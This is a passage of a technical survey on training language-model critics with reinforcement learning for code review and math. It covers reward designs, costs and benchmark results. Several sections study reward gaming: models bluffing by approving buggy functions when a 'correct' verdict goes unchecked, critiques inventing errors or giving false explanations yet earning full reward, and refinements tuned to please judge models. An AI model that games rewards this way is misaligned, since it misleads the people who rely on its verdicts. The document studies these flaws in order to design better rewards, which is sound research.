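### Adding the verdict and fix rewards

RefCritic rewards both judging and helping. For each critique, the generator writes $m$ refinements, and the reward is

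$$r = r_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{refine}}, \qquad r_{\text{refine}} = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R(y'_j) & \text{if } R(y)=0 \text{ and } v(c)=0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second part of the reward is the share of refinements that are correct. It counts only if the first answer was wrong and the critic judged it wrong. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much refinements count relative to verdicts.

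Four critiques of the same wrong answer illustrate the effect of this condition. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the generator writes one refinement after each critique, whatever the verdict. Critiques A and B correctly reject the answer, but only A leads to a fix. Critiques C and D wrongly approve it. The answer stays wrong after C, but the generator happens to fix it after D.

| Critique | Verdict | Refinement | Fix reward | Advantage | Summed reward | Advantage |
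|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Incorrect | Right | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.51 |
| B | Incorrect | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.30 |
| C | Correct | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.90 |
| D | Correct | Right | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.90 |

The fix reward gives D's false approval the same score as A's useful criticism, and it penalizes B for the generator's failure. The summed reward makes A much more likely, B slightly more likely, and C and D less likely. A verdict reward alone would give A and B +1 and C and D −1, so the critic would learn nothing from the success of A's advice.

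The fix reward can work despite luck. If real criticism leads to a repair 30% of the time and false approval only 10% of the time, then over many groups the reward will favour real criticism. The problem is worse when the generator does about equally well after either, because the reward then gives the critic no reason to get the verdict right.

Critique-RL also adds the two rewards, but only in its second stage, after a first stage with the verdict reward alone. Its sum has no condition on the fix part:

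$$r = R(y') + \beta_1 r_{\text{verdict}}$$

With this formula, A earns $1+\beta_1$, B earns $\beta_1$, C earns nothing and D earns 1. If $\beta_1$ is below 1, the lucky false approval (D) still scores higher than the correct rejection that failed (B). Critique-RL partly counters this by penalizing drift from the critic produced by the first stage.

Under the condition in RefCritic, the critic earns 1 for approving a right answer and 0 for rejecting it, even if the generator would have ignored the mistaken criticism. This fits how Tang and colleagues use the critic, since the generator revises an answer only after the critic rejects it.

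### Rewarding an error that a check confirms

Even the summed reward doesn't check whether the error that the critique describes exists. A confirmed-error reward does, by requiring evidence that a separate program can test. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study such a reward for models that judge short Python functions. A model that calls a function buggy must supply a counterexample, which is an input on which the function gives the wrong result:

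$$r_{\text{error}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the verdict is "buggy" and the counterexample works} \\ b & \text{if the verdict is "correct"} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is "buggy" and the counterexample fails} \end{cases}$$

One example function should return the $n$-th term of an arithmetic sequence with first term $a$ and step $d$, $a + (n-1)d$, but it computes $a + (n-2)d$. For $a = 1$, $d = 2$ and $n = 5$, it returns 7 instead of 9. A model that proposes these inputs receives the reward $r$.

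A model receives a reward of $b$ for the verdict "correct" without any check of that verdict, because tests can show that a program is wrong but can't prove that it is right. To study bugs that tests miss, Bottman and Oblomkov give this reward even for functions they know to be buggy. A model can therefore bluff by approving a buggy function, and it receives $b$ every time.

Whether it learns to do so depends mainly on the ratio of $r$ to $b$. Let $p$ be the share of the model's counterexamples for buggy functions that work. Looking for the bug earns $pr$ on average and bluffing earns $b$, so bug-finding pays better when

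$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1.$$

A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder started with $p = 0.735$. If $r$ and $b$ were equal, it would get more reward by bluffing than by searching for bugs. Searching is worthwhile only if $r$ is at least 1.36 times $b$.

The full condition is stricter at the start of training. No counterexample can work on a correct function, so the model learns to answer "correct" on those functions and starts to do so on buggy ones too. Bottman and Oblomkov write the condition as $\tilde{p}r/b > 1 + \kappa$, where $\tilde{p}$ is the current success rate, weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ measures the effect of the correct functions. This effect fades once the model answers almost all of the correct functions consistently. Models with $pr/b$ just above 1 therefore bluffed more at first and then recovered, and no run with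 $pr/b$ above 1 ended in near-total bluffing.

Setting $r$ very high causes the opposite mistake. When $pr/b$ was 2, two code models recognised correct functions about as often as before training. When it was 3, they recognised only 45% and 52% of them and called the rest buggy. The useful range in these experiments was fairly narrow. Its exact limits may not carry over to other critics, because Bottman and Oblomkov used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and they note that the division moves the threshold.

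A program can't test a claimed gap in a written proof in the same way. Shao and colleagues instead use a second model to score whether the errors a critique reports exist and justify its verdict, and they multiply the reward for the verdict by that score. A critique that reaches the right verdict by inventing errors can therefore lose its whole reward. If the score and the reward were added, it would keep the part for the verdict.

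### When a model has to judge the result

Conversations and summaries have no tests or known answers, so the fix reward needs a substitute. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, ask a judge model whether the refinement is better than the first answer. Their method, RCO, defines the critique utility as the probability that the judge prefers the refinement:

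$$\text{CU}(c) = P\left(y' \succ y \mid y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y, c)\right)$$

To estimate a critique's utility, the generator writes five refinements based on it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then compares each refinement with the original answer twice, once in each order, because a judge model may favour whichever text comes first. A win for the refinement counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the utility is the average of the ten judgments.

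RCO also differs from GRPO in how it uses the reward. The critic doesn't write new critiques during training. Instead, an untrained critic writes four critiques of each answer in advance, and training changes how likely the new critic is to write each of them. The derivation starts from a common goal in RL, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the untrained critic $p$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\theta}\left[\text{CU}(c)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p\right)$$

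The last term measures how far the new critic $p_\theta$ has moved, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for it. This problem has a known solution, $p^*(c) = p(c)\exp(\text{CU}(c)/\beta)/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives a target for each critique:

$$\log\frac{p^*(c)}{p(c)} = \frac{\text{CU}(c)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

Yu and colleagues estimate $Z$ by averaging $\exp(\text{CU}/\beta)$ over the $N = 4$ critiques. They then train the critic to hit the targets by minimising the squared error:

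$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RCO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(c_i)}{p(c_i)} + \log Z - \frac{\text{CU}(c_i)}{\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

For example, suppose four critiques have utilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The loss reaches zero when the best critique is 1.90 times as likely as before, the two middle ones 0.86 times and the worst 0.38 times. The size of each change depends on the utilities, whereas a method that learns only which of two critiques is better ignores how much better it is.

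Yu and colleagues compared RCO with a more direct approach, in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, chose between pairs of critiques. CriticGPT had used human raters for this. They then trained the critic on the judge's choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the other. The table shows the results for critics based on LLaMA-2-7B. The last column gives the share of refinements that pass the tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Of the first answers, 35.8% passed.

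| Training | Utility on code | Utility on all tasks | MBPP passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 70.8 | 36.2% |
| Judged preferences between critiques | 62.1 | 72.3 | 36.4% |
| RCO | 72.5 | 81.1 | 39.7% |

A model also judged the utilities in this table. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied the training signal and GPT-4 did the evaluation, so part of the gain could come from refinements that appeal to judge models without being more correct. On code, RCO's critic gained almost 13 points in utility over the untrained critic, but fewer than 4 points in tests passed on MBPP, where a program runs the tests. The improvement was large on grade-school mathematics, where the known answers give a firmer standard. Accuracy after refinement was 48.9% with the untrained critic, 55.3% with judged preferences and 64.3% with RCO.

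People also compared the LLaMA-3-8B versions of the critics on 200 answers. They preferred RCO's critique in 38% of cases and the critique from the model trained on judged preferences in 29.5%. The gap was much wider for the resulting refinements, at 47.5% to 27%. The critics trained on judged preferences wrote thorough analyses, but their suggestions tended to be vague.

This supports rewarding a critique for its results rather than its appearance, though the comparison changes both the training signal and the loss. RCO's loss uses numerical scores instead of pairwise choices. RCO kept its lead with only two critiques per answer and one refinement per critique, so extra samples don't explain the lead. The choice of judge seems to matter little. Four other judges, including the untrained critic, gave similar results, and only a fifth, weak judge did clearly worse.

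Judging a critic only by the refined answer can still reward or penalize it for the generator's ability. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) point out that a capable generator may improve its answer without following the critique, and a weak one may fail to carry out good advice. They gave the same critiques of written work to smaller and larger generators, and the larger ones followed the advice more closely and improved more. A larger critic wrote critiques that a judge model rated more highly, but the revised texts were hardly better on average.

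Their reward, TAISCORE, comes from a judge that reads the task, first answer, critique and refinement together. The judge checks whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed it and whether that weakness improved, then gives a score from 1 to 10. Critique A in the earlier example would score poorly under this reward if the successful refinement had nothing to do with its advice. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way did better than critics rewarded only for the quality of the critique or only for the quality of the refinement. As with RCO, the whole system depends on the judge's scores, and no test can show whether those scores are right for the tasks used here.

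### What the rewards cost

A verdict reward needs only the critiques. Every reward based on refinements also needs the generator to write new answers, and the number of new answers grows quickly.

| Method | Critiques per answer | Refinements per critique | Refinements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCritic, verdict reward only | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| CTRL | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| RefCritic, with fix reward | 8 | 8 | up to 64 |
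| RCO | 4 | 5 | 20, plus 40 judgments |

Xie and colleagues used four initial answers to each of CTRL's 18,820 problems and went through the data twice. This required about 1.2 million refinements, each followed by a run of the tests. They had first tried PPO, which doesn't need a group of critiques for each answer, but its value network gave unstable estimates of critique quality.

Tang and colleagues reduced the computation needed by setting $\lambda$ to 0 for the first 600 training steps, so the generator wrote no refinements. They then set it to 1 for 300 steps. With 128 answers per step, this second phase needed up to 2.5 million refinements. The true number may be lower because the formula uses refinements only for wrong answers that the critic rejects.

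The extra refinements make the reward less noisy. Suppose one critique leads to a fix 40% of the time and another 20% of the time. With one refinement each, the better critique gets the higher reward in only 32% of cases, and they tie in 56%. With eight refinements each, the better critique gets the higher reward in about 73% of cases. Whether this justifies eight times as many refinements depends on how else a developer could use the computing time, such as for critiques of more answers.

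## Does rewarding successful fixes produce better code critics?

CTRL is the best evidence that rewarding successful fixes produces better code critics, at least on hard competition problems. Xie and colleagues trained the critic in two stages and tested it after each. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), its critiques helped the generator no more than an untrained critic's did. After reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward for successful fixes, the generator solved about 50% more problems than it did alone. Most of the improvement between the two stages came from revisions breaking fewer correct programs.

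### How CTRL trains its critic

The critic and the generator both start as the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, but only the critic changes during training. Xie and colleagues chose this size after a trial in which 7-billion-parameter critics often made programs worse, even when given test results.

The 18,820 training problems come from TACO, a larger collection from competitive programming sites. The researchers removed malformed problems and overlaps with their benchmarks.

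In the first stage, the generator writes a program for each problem and a sandbox runs it against the tests. The model then writes a critique with the help of a hint, which depends on the result:

- If every test passes, the hint says that the program is correct and recommends brief, positive feedback.
- If every test fails, the hint says that the program is entirely wrong and recommends asking for a fresh start.
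- If some tests pass, the hint gives an input, the expected output and the actual output.
- If the program crashes, the hint gives the faulty code and the error message.

The model must not mention the hint in its critique, and the researchers discard any critique that does. They then fine-tune the critic on the remaining critiques, without the hints.

These hints help the generator solve more problems. On CodeContests, it solved 7.88% of problems by itself, 8.97% after seeing the raw test results, and 11.76% when the untrained model first turned those results into a critique. SFT did not teach the critic to match this gain without the test results. Without them, the fine-tuned critic brought the generator to only 8.36%, the same as the untrained critic.

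The second stage uses GRPO and the fix reward, with eight critiques of each program and one refinement per critique. If $\pi_\theta$ is the critic and $g$ the fixed generator, the probability of a refinement $y'$ is

$$P_\theta(y' \mid x, y) = \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\, g(y' \mid x, y, c).$$

The reward therefore depends on two random samples, the critique and the refinement. This noise is one reason PPO's value network was unstable. The network has to predict the reward from a partly written critique so that training can reward or penalize particular tokens. Xie and colleagues argue that the quality of a critique depends on the whole text, which makes it hard to tell which part earned the reward. A sentence that identifies the right bug may not help if bad advice follows it. GRPO doesn't need this prediction, but it gives every token in a critique the same credit, so false statements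 are rewarded too when the critique leads to a successful fix.

### Where the improvement came from

The table shows results on CodeContests after one round of criticism. All figures are shares of all problems.

| Critic | Solved | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| CTRL after SFT | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL after SFT and RL | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
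| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |

SFT and RL each raised the repair rate by about 1.2 percentage points. SFT also raised the regression rate, the rate at which correct programs became incorrect, from 1.82% to 3.03%, which cancelled out the gain in repairs. RL cut the regression rate to 0.85%, which accounts for almost two thirds of its 3.4-point gain. OpenAI's GPT-4o led to slightly more repairs than CTRL but broke more than twice as many correct programs.

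Xie and colleagues measured the critic's verdicts by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect programs. It rose from 61.19 to 68.55 with SFT and only to 69.10 with RL. On these figures, most of the critic's improvement in judging came from SFT, even though nearly all of the net benefit to the generator came from RL.

The average hides a change in the verdicts, however. The two F1 scores were 95.54 and 41.26 after SFT, and 93.19 and 45.02 after RL. The paper assigns the higher score in each pair to passing programs, which can't be right if only about 8% of programs pass, so the labels are probably swapped. With the labels switched back and 7.88% of programs correct, the scores imply roughly these rates:

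| Critic | Correct programs approved | Incorrect programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66% | 81% |
| CTRL after SFT | 37% | 96% |
| CTRL after SFT and RL | 63% | 90% |

If this reconstruction is right, SFT made the critic reject far too many programs, but its score still rose because most programs were wrong. The generator then received unnecessary criticism of nearly two thirds of its correct programs, which would explain why it broke so many of them. RL undid most of this damage and kept over half of the improvement on incorrect programs.

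The fix reward encourages such a change. A critic that rejects a correct program risks losing a reward of 1 that it would probably have received. It loses little reward by approving a wrong program, since even the trained critic led to repairs of only about 5% of wrong programs.

### Several rounds, and how many problems are involved

The generator can also send each refinement back to the critic until the critic approves it. CTRL trained on single rounds only, but further rounds still helped. The generator solved 14.18% of problems after two rounds, 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five, and the regression rate stayed below 1%. Five rounds with the untrained critic reached 9.21%, and five with GPT-4o reached 12.48%. These results compare critics with one another, but they don't show how well the generator would do with six independent attempts and some way to choose among them.

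The differences involve few problems. The percentages are consistent with five runs over the 165 CodeContests test problems, which would mean the generator solved 13 problems per run on its own, about 14 with the SFT critic, 19 with the RL critic and 27 after five rounds. The drop in the regression rate amounts to fewer than four problems per run. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of luck in sampling, but it doesn't make the problem set larger or more varied.

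The gains on two other benchmarks were smaller. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, one round with CTRL raised the generator's score from 30.54% to 33.21%, or about three of what appear to be 112 problems. With the untrained critic, the generator scored 32.14%, so training the critic added only about one problem. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stricter tests, the score rose from 77.83% to 78.84%, or about four of 378 problems. Five rounds did hardly better than one on LiveCodeBench and slightly worse on MBPP+.

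MBPP+ left little room for improvement, but that doesn't explain the result on LiveCodeBench, where more than two thirds of the first programs failed. Xie and colleagues tested the SFT critic only on CodeContests, so it is unknown how much SFT and RL each contributed on the other benchmarks.

CTRL's critiques also made programs slower. On LiveCodeBench, 10.54% of the generator's first programs exceeded the time limit. That share rose to 16.61% after revision with CTRL's critiques and fell to 8.93% with GPT-4o's. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to more comprehensive programs.

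One of the CTRL paper's examples suggests another cause. The task was to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most $k$ zeros or at most $k$ ones. The generator's program efficiently counted the substrings that met each condition and added the two totals, so it counted substrings that met both conditions twice. CTRL's critique correctly identified this overlap but also included a false claim that the program skipped some substrings. It recommended checking every substring separately with nested loops, which gives the right count but takes much longer on long strings. Subtracting the overlap would have fixed the count and kept the program fast.

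CTRL's critiques generally led to large rewrites. On a scale where 1 means identical code, the average similarity between the first program and the revised version was 0.31 with CTRL and 0.48 with the untrained critic. Some of CTRL's repairs may therefore come from starting over with a different method, which doesn't require the critique to identify the original bug correctly.

### What a verdict reward teaches about code

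RL barely changed CTRL's macro F1, but CTRL's training didn't reward correct verdicts. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) rewarded critics directly for picking the one fully correct program from a list of two to five. Its 14-billion-parameter critic was right 88.0% of the time on new problems, compared with about 32% for random guessing.

They also trained critics with DPO on a fixed set of responses, so those critics did not learn from their own latest output. The 14-billion-parameter DPO critic scored 82.6%. The gap between RL and DPO was much wider for the smallest critics, with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 49.6% with RL and 21.7% with DPO. On harder lists, where the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests, the gap disappeared for the largest critics, which scored 66.8% with RL and 67.6% with DPO.

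Training a model to judge code can also make it better at writing code. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) turned some of a set of 23,069 programming problems into critique tasks. On an ordinary problem, the model writes a program, and its reward is the share of tests the program passes. On a critique task, the model reads another model's program and receives the verdict reward. The table shows the average score of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on coding benchmarks after training on different mixtures of the two tasks.

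| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 44.8 |
| Ordinary RL, no critique tasks | 45.7 |
| 20% critique tasks | 47.2 |
| 50% critique tasks | 46.2 |
| 100% critique tasks | 44.5 |

Training on critiques alone did worse than ordinary RL and left the model's scores about the same as before training. Ruan and colleagues suggest that critique-only training pushes the model towards judging programs and away from writing complete ones. Training with a 20% share of critiques also beat ordinary RL on the 8-billion-parameter model, by 51.5 to 49.8. These gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers used LiveCodeBench both to choose the best version of each model and to test it.

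The verdict labels were also imperfect because the researchers counted a program as correct if it passed at least 80% of its tests, to allow for good programs that time out. A critique that caught a real bug in a program labeled correct would therefore receive no reward.

Better coding did not make the model a useful critic of its own work. The 4-billion-parameter model wrote ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and 64 critiques of each program. Choosing the program that the most critiques approved did not improve results.

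A separate critic can help to train a coder too. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, trained one alongside a coder with supervised losses. The critic learned to predict whether each program would pass, to score passing programs above failing ones and to name the type of failure. Its score then adjusted the coder's advantage under GRPO:

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage from the tests, $S_i$ is the critic's score on the same standardised scale, and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight of 0.5. The factor $\rho$ measures how closely the critic's ranking of the programs agrees with the test results. A critic whose scores are unrelated to the results has a $\rho$ near zero and little influence. With Qwen3-8B, the coder averaged 48.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 44.9 for RL with tests alone.

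### Useful advice without a fix reward

A fix reward takes a lot of compute when the generator is a coding agent, which may need more than a hundred steps to repair a bug in a large project. Testing eight critiques would require running the agent to completion eight times. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Steer, Don't Solve* by using a judge model.

Gandhi and colleagues' critics have 4 or 8 billion parameters and read the agent's work every five or ten steps. They point out errors, such as repeating a command that keeps failing, and suggest a general direction without writing code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the critiques for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers didn't select these critiques by whether the agent completed its task, because they thought success depended more on the agent than on the critic.

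After SFT, much of the student's advice was vague, as RefCritic's had been in mathematics. A separate judge model rated 67% of the teacher's critiques as both correct and specific, but only 29% of the student's. Another 53% of the student's critiques gave broadly correct advice with too little detail, and 18% recommended the wrong steps.

The researchers then had the 4-billion-parameter critic write ten critiques at each point. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the best and worst based on correctness and clarity, and DPO trained the critic to prefer the best to the worst. The researchers tested six agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests. Depending on the agent, SFT raised the share of issues resolved by 1.2 to 14.4 points over the untrained critic, and DPO added 0.6 to 5.0 points. With the trained critic, the agents resolved 5.6 to 16.0 points more issues than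 they did alone.

A critic can therefore learn to give useful advice without a reward for successful fixes, if a strong model is available to write examples and judge the results. The experiment leaves open whether a fix reward would have worked better.

### Reviewers trained on confirmed bugs

A code reviewer checks a proposed change to a program before other people rely on it. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on changes that each contained a known defect, and the best agent found only about a third of the defects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which used a different set of human-verified bugs, more reasoning raised detection from 36% to 57% at 23 times the cost.

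Developers can train a code reviewer using bugs that have since been fixed. They trace each bug back to the change that introduced it, then reward the model for finding it there. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, used this method to train a reviewer from an open model for Cognition, a company that makes coding tools. In one training example, a program held a lock while calling a function that might need the same lock, so it could wait forever.

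The reviewer lists the bugs that it finds, and training compares them with the known ones. Precision $P$ is the share of reported bugs that match a known bug, and recall $R$ is the share of known bugs that the reviewer reports. The reward is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}P + R.$$

If a change has two known bugs and the reviewer reports only one, the reviewer's list scores $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. If the change has no known bugs, an empty list scores 1.5 and any other list scores 0. A list also scores 0 if any entry combines two separate issues.

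The formula gives precision less weight than recall, although the team wanted to reduce false alarms. The reason is that the reward approximates an overall score for the average precision and recall across all changes:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

An early version with $\beta = 1$ flagged many harmless changes, so the team switched to $\beta = 0.5$, which emphasises precision. They couldn't use $F_\beta$ as the reward for each change, because the average of many such scores differs from the score of the averages. They therefore used a linear approximation around the model's starting point. The weight of precision relative to recall in that approximation is

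$$\frac{\partial F_\beta/\partial P}{\partial F_\beta/\partial R} = \frac{R^2}{\beta^2P^2}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, this ratio is one half when precision is about 2.8 times recall, so the reward's weights imply that the model started with much higher precision than recall. From the same starting point, $\beta = 1$ would have given precision an eighth of recall's weight.

RL reduced the F1 gap between the model and Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.09 to zero on new bugs from the same pipeline as the training data. On bugs from Cognition's own code, which the team had kept out of training, the gap fell from 0.49 to 0.29. The model had thus learned something general about finding bugs, but much of its skill was specific to the training data.

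Known bugs are also an incomplete standard. If the reviewer finds a real bug that nobody has fixed yet, training treats it as a false alarm.

Speed was the main reason to train a specialised model. Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) describes Opus 4.6 as the only existing model good enough to ship, but too slow and expensive to run whenever a programmer asked for a check. The specialised model is about ten times faster. Feng and colleagues first trained it only to find bugs, then added a penalty for slow answers. When they trained it for both goals from the start, it learned to give quick, shallow reviews that missed real bugs.

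OpenAI also chose to limit false alarms, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They argue that a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking it and the expected harm from a false alarm combined. Programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer. OpenAI trained the model specifically for code review but didn't publish the method, so we can't tell from this figure how much RL contributed.

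Other groups reward the text of a review when they have no confirmed bug to compare it with. *CRScore++* (2025) combines judgments from a language model with warnings from programs that detect common coding problems. *Sphinx* (2026) uses a checklist derived from the code change and penalises length, since a longer review can cover more items without being more useful.

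## What does reinforcement learning add to critics of mathematics?

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes critics of mathematics much better at finding errors and makes their advice somewhat more useful. The evidence comes mainly from DeepCritic, whose tests measure how well a critic locates the first wrong step, and RefCritic, whose tests measure how much a generator gains from reading the critique. In both systems, a reward for correct verdicts produced most or all of the improvement from RL, even though this reward does not score the critique's explanation or advice.

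### DeepCritic's training critiques

Yang and colleagues noticed that small models tend to repeat a solution's own reasoning and then approve it. To get better examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they took solutions from PRM800K, where people had labelled each step, and had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct criticise them in three passes:

1. The model reads the whole solution but criticises only one step at a time, up to the first wrong step.
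2. It reads its own critique of that step, then either checks the step in a different way or looks for flaws in the critique. The researchers sample 16 of these second critiques and keep one whose judgment matches the human label.
3. It merges the two critiques into one text that reads like a single train of thought, including the second thoughts.

The researchers kept a solution only if the second critiques matched the human labels on every step. This left about 4,500 solutions, with 27,806 critiques of single steps. The first critique was usually already right, and the second pass corrected only 4.7% of them overall, but 14% of those on wrong steps. Since each critique stops at the first wrong step, the 4,100 wrong steps in the data imply that about nine in ten of these solutions were wrong.

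Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the merged critiques, then trained it with GRPO. The critic wrote eight critiques for each solution. A critique earned a reward of 1 if it correctly identified the first wrong step, or correctly found no error, and 0 otherwise. They ran the GRPO stage twice from the same fine-tuned critic, once with 40,700 human-labelled solutions and once with 14,200 that they labelled automatically.

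### Labelling steps automatically

A wrong final answer shows that a solution contains an error, but not where the error is. To locate it, a program can cut the solution off after each step and have a model finish it several times. If the steps so far are correct, many of the continuations should reach the known answer.

Suppose a shop cuts the price of an $80 jacket by 25% and later raises the new price by 10%. The correct final price is $66. The table shows a wrong solution, with invented results for eight continuations from each step.

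| Step | Continuations that reach $66 |
|---|---|
| 1. 25% of $80 is $20. | 7 of 8 |
| 2. The reduced price is $60. | 8 of 8 |
| 3. The increase is 10% of $80, or $8. | 0 of 8 |
| 4. The final price is $68. | 0 of 8 |

Let $\hat q_i$ be the share of continuations from step $i$ that succeed. DeepCritic's rule labels step $k$ as the first wrong step if

$$\hat q_i > \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ for every } i < k \quad\text{and}\quad \hat q_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \ge k.$$

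Here the rule picks step 3. The researchers discard a solution if no step meets both conditions, which would happen here if two of the eight continuations from step 3 noticed the mistake and reached $66. If five of them did, the rule would wrongly pick step 4. A solution with the right final answer counts as correct only if more than half of the continuations from each step succeed.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared sampled labels with human ones and found that some were placed too early and others too late. A label may come too early because a weak model fails to finish a correct partial solution, or too late because a strong model repairs a mistake. On problems that the model could usually solve, misplaced labels tended to fall shortly after the true error.

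Ding and colleagues reduced the effect of these errors by adjusting for how often the model solves the problem from scratch. If it does so half the time and 40% of its continuations from a given step succeed, the step scores 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. They used these adjusted scores near the suspected error, where a strict label is most likely to be off by a step or two. Along with more careful selection of solutions, this raised a classifier's F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1.

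Without such precautions, sampled labels can be much worse than human ones. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained separate classifiers on labels from three sources. The classifier trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples reached an average F1 of 56.5 on ProcessBench. The one trained on 860,000 examples with sampled labels reached 40.1, and the one trained on the same 860,000 examples labelled by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reached 46.5. The classifier trained on sampled labels approved only 41% of the correct solutions to Olympiad problems in one part of the benchmark, while the one trained on human labels approved 87%.

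Zhang and colleagues argue that sampling measures the wrong thing, because the chance of reaching the right answer depends on the model that continues the solution as well as on the step. They got better results by keeping only the roughly 40% of solutions for which sampling and the judge model placed the error at the same location.

### How much RL improved error-finding

Yang and colleagues tested DeepCritic on six sets of solutions, including the four parts of ProcessBench. When a solution is wrong, the critic has to name the first wrong step. All numbers in the table are averages over the six sets.

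| Critic | F1 | Accuracy on wrong solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.1 | 21.9% | 83.9% |
| After SFT | 54.1 | 40.6% | 82.3% |
| After SFT and RL, automatic labels | 63.5 | 53.4% | 78.5% |
| After SFT and RL, human labels | 67.1 | 56.9% | 81.9% |

RL added 13 of the 33 points that the best critic gained, and SFT added the other 20. With automatic labels, RL added 9.4 points.

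The gap between the two RL critics was only 3.6 points, much smaller than Zhang and colleagues found for classifiers. DeepCritic's stricter rule probably helped by discarding doubtful solutions. The automatic labels didn't entirely replace human ones, because both critics had first gone through SFT on critiques that the researchers selected with human labels. The gap also reflects the amount of data, since the human-labelled set was almost three times as large.

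Almost all of the improvement came from catching more errors. The critic also became better at approving correct solutions to grade-school problems, but worse at it on one of the two Olympiad-level sets. On that set, the untrained critic approved 86.4% of correct solutions, the SFT critic 76.7%, the best RL critic 72.9%, and the critic trained with automatic labels 68.4%.

The labelling rule may have contributed to these false alarms. It accepts a correct solution only if Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can usually complete it from every step, which excludes many correct solutions to hard problems. A critic trained on the remaining data could learn to associate difficulty with error.

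Shi and Jin (2025) describe a related problem with *Heimdall*, a ByteDance critic that only gives verdicts. It did worse when its training data included problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. They argue that such data teaches a critic to recognise hard problems instead of looking for mistakes. Yang and colleagues also removed these problems, but a hard problem left in the data could still have many more wrong solutions than right ones.

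### The right step for the wrong reason

DeepCritic's reward depends only on the step number, so a critique can earn full reward even if its explanation is false. The DeepCritic paper's opening example seems to be such a case. The problem is to find the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution uses $x$ for the first integer and sets the sum, $4x + 12$, equal to $y^2$. Its second step concludes that $y-2$ and $y+2$ must both be divisible by 4.

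Yang and colleagues mark this step as wrong. DeepCritic also marked it wrong, but the untrained model marked it correct. DeepCritic's critique sets $y = 2k$, obtains $x = k^2 - 3$, and objects that $y$ only has to be even.

But the solution's conclusion is true. Since $x$ is even, $k$ must be odd, so $y - 2 = 2(k-1)$ and $y + 2 = 2(k+1)$ are both multiples of 4. DeepCritic's critique omits the condition that $x$ is even. Its weaker condition would allow $y = 4$, which gives the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7. A generator that followed this advice could answer 16 instead of the correct 36 (6 + 8 + 10 + 12). The step does lack a proper justification, but that isn't the critique's objection.

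The critique in the paper's one complete case study has a similar fault. One step of the solution multiplies the remainders of $2^n$ and $2^{n+1}$ after division by 5 to get the remainder of $2^{n+2}$. This fails for $n = 0$, where the product is 1 × 2 = 2 but $2^2$ leaves a remainder of 4. DeepCritic approved that step and rejected the next one. These examples show that step accuracy can overstate how well a critic identifies what went wrong, though two are too few to show how common such critiques are.

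The critiques still helped on the whole. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 74.0% of the 500 problems in MATH500 by itself and 77.2% after revising its answers with DeepCritic's critiques. Critiques from the untrained model lowered its score to 72.2%. Yang and colleagues didn't run this test with the SFT critic, so the results don't show how much RL improved the critiques.

### RL without example critiques

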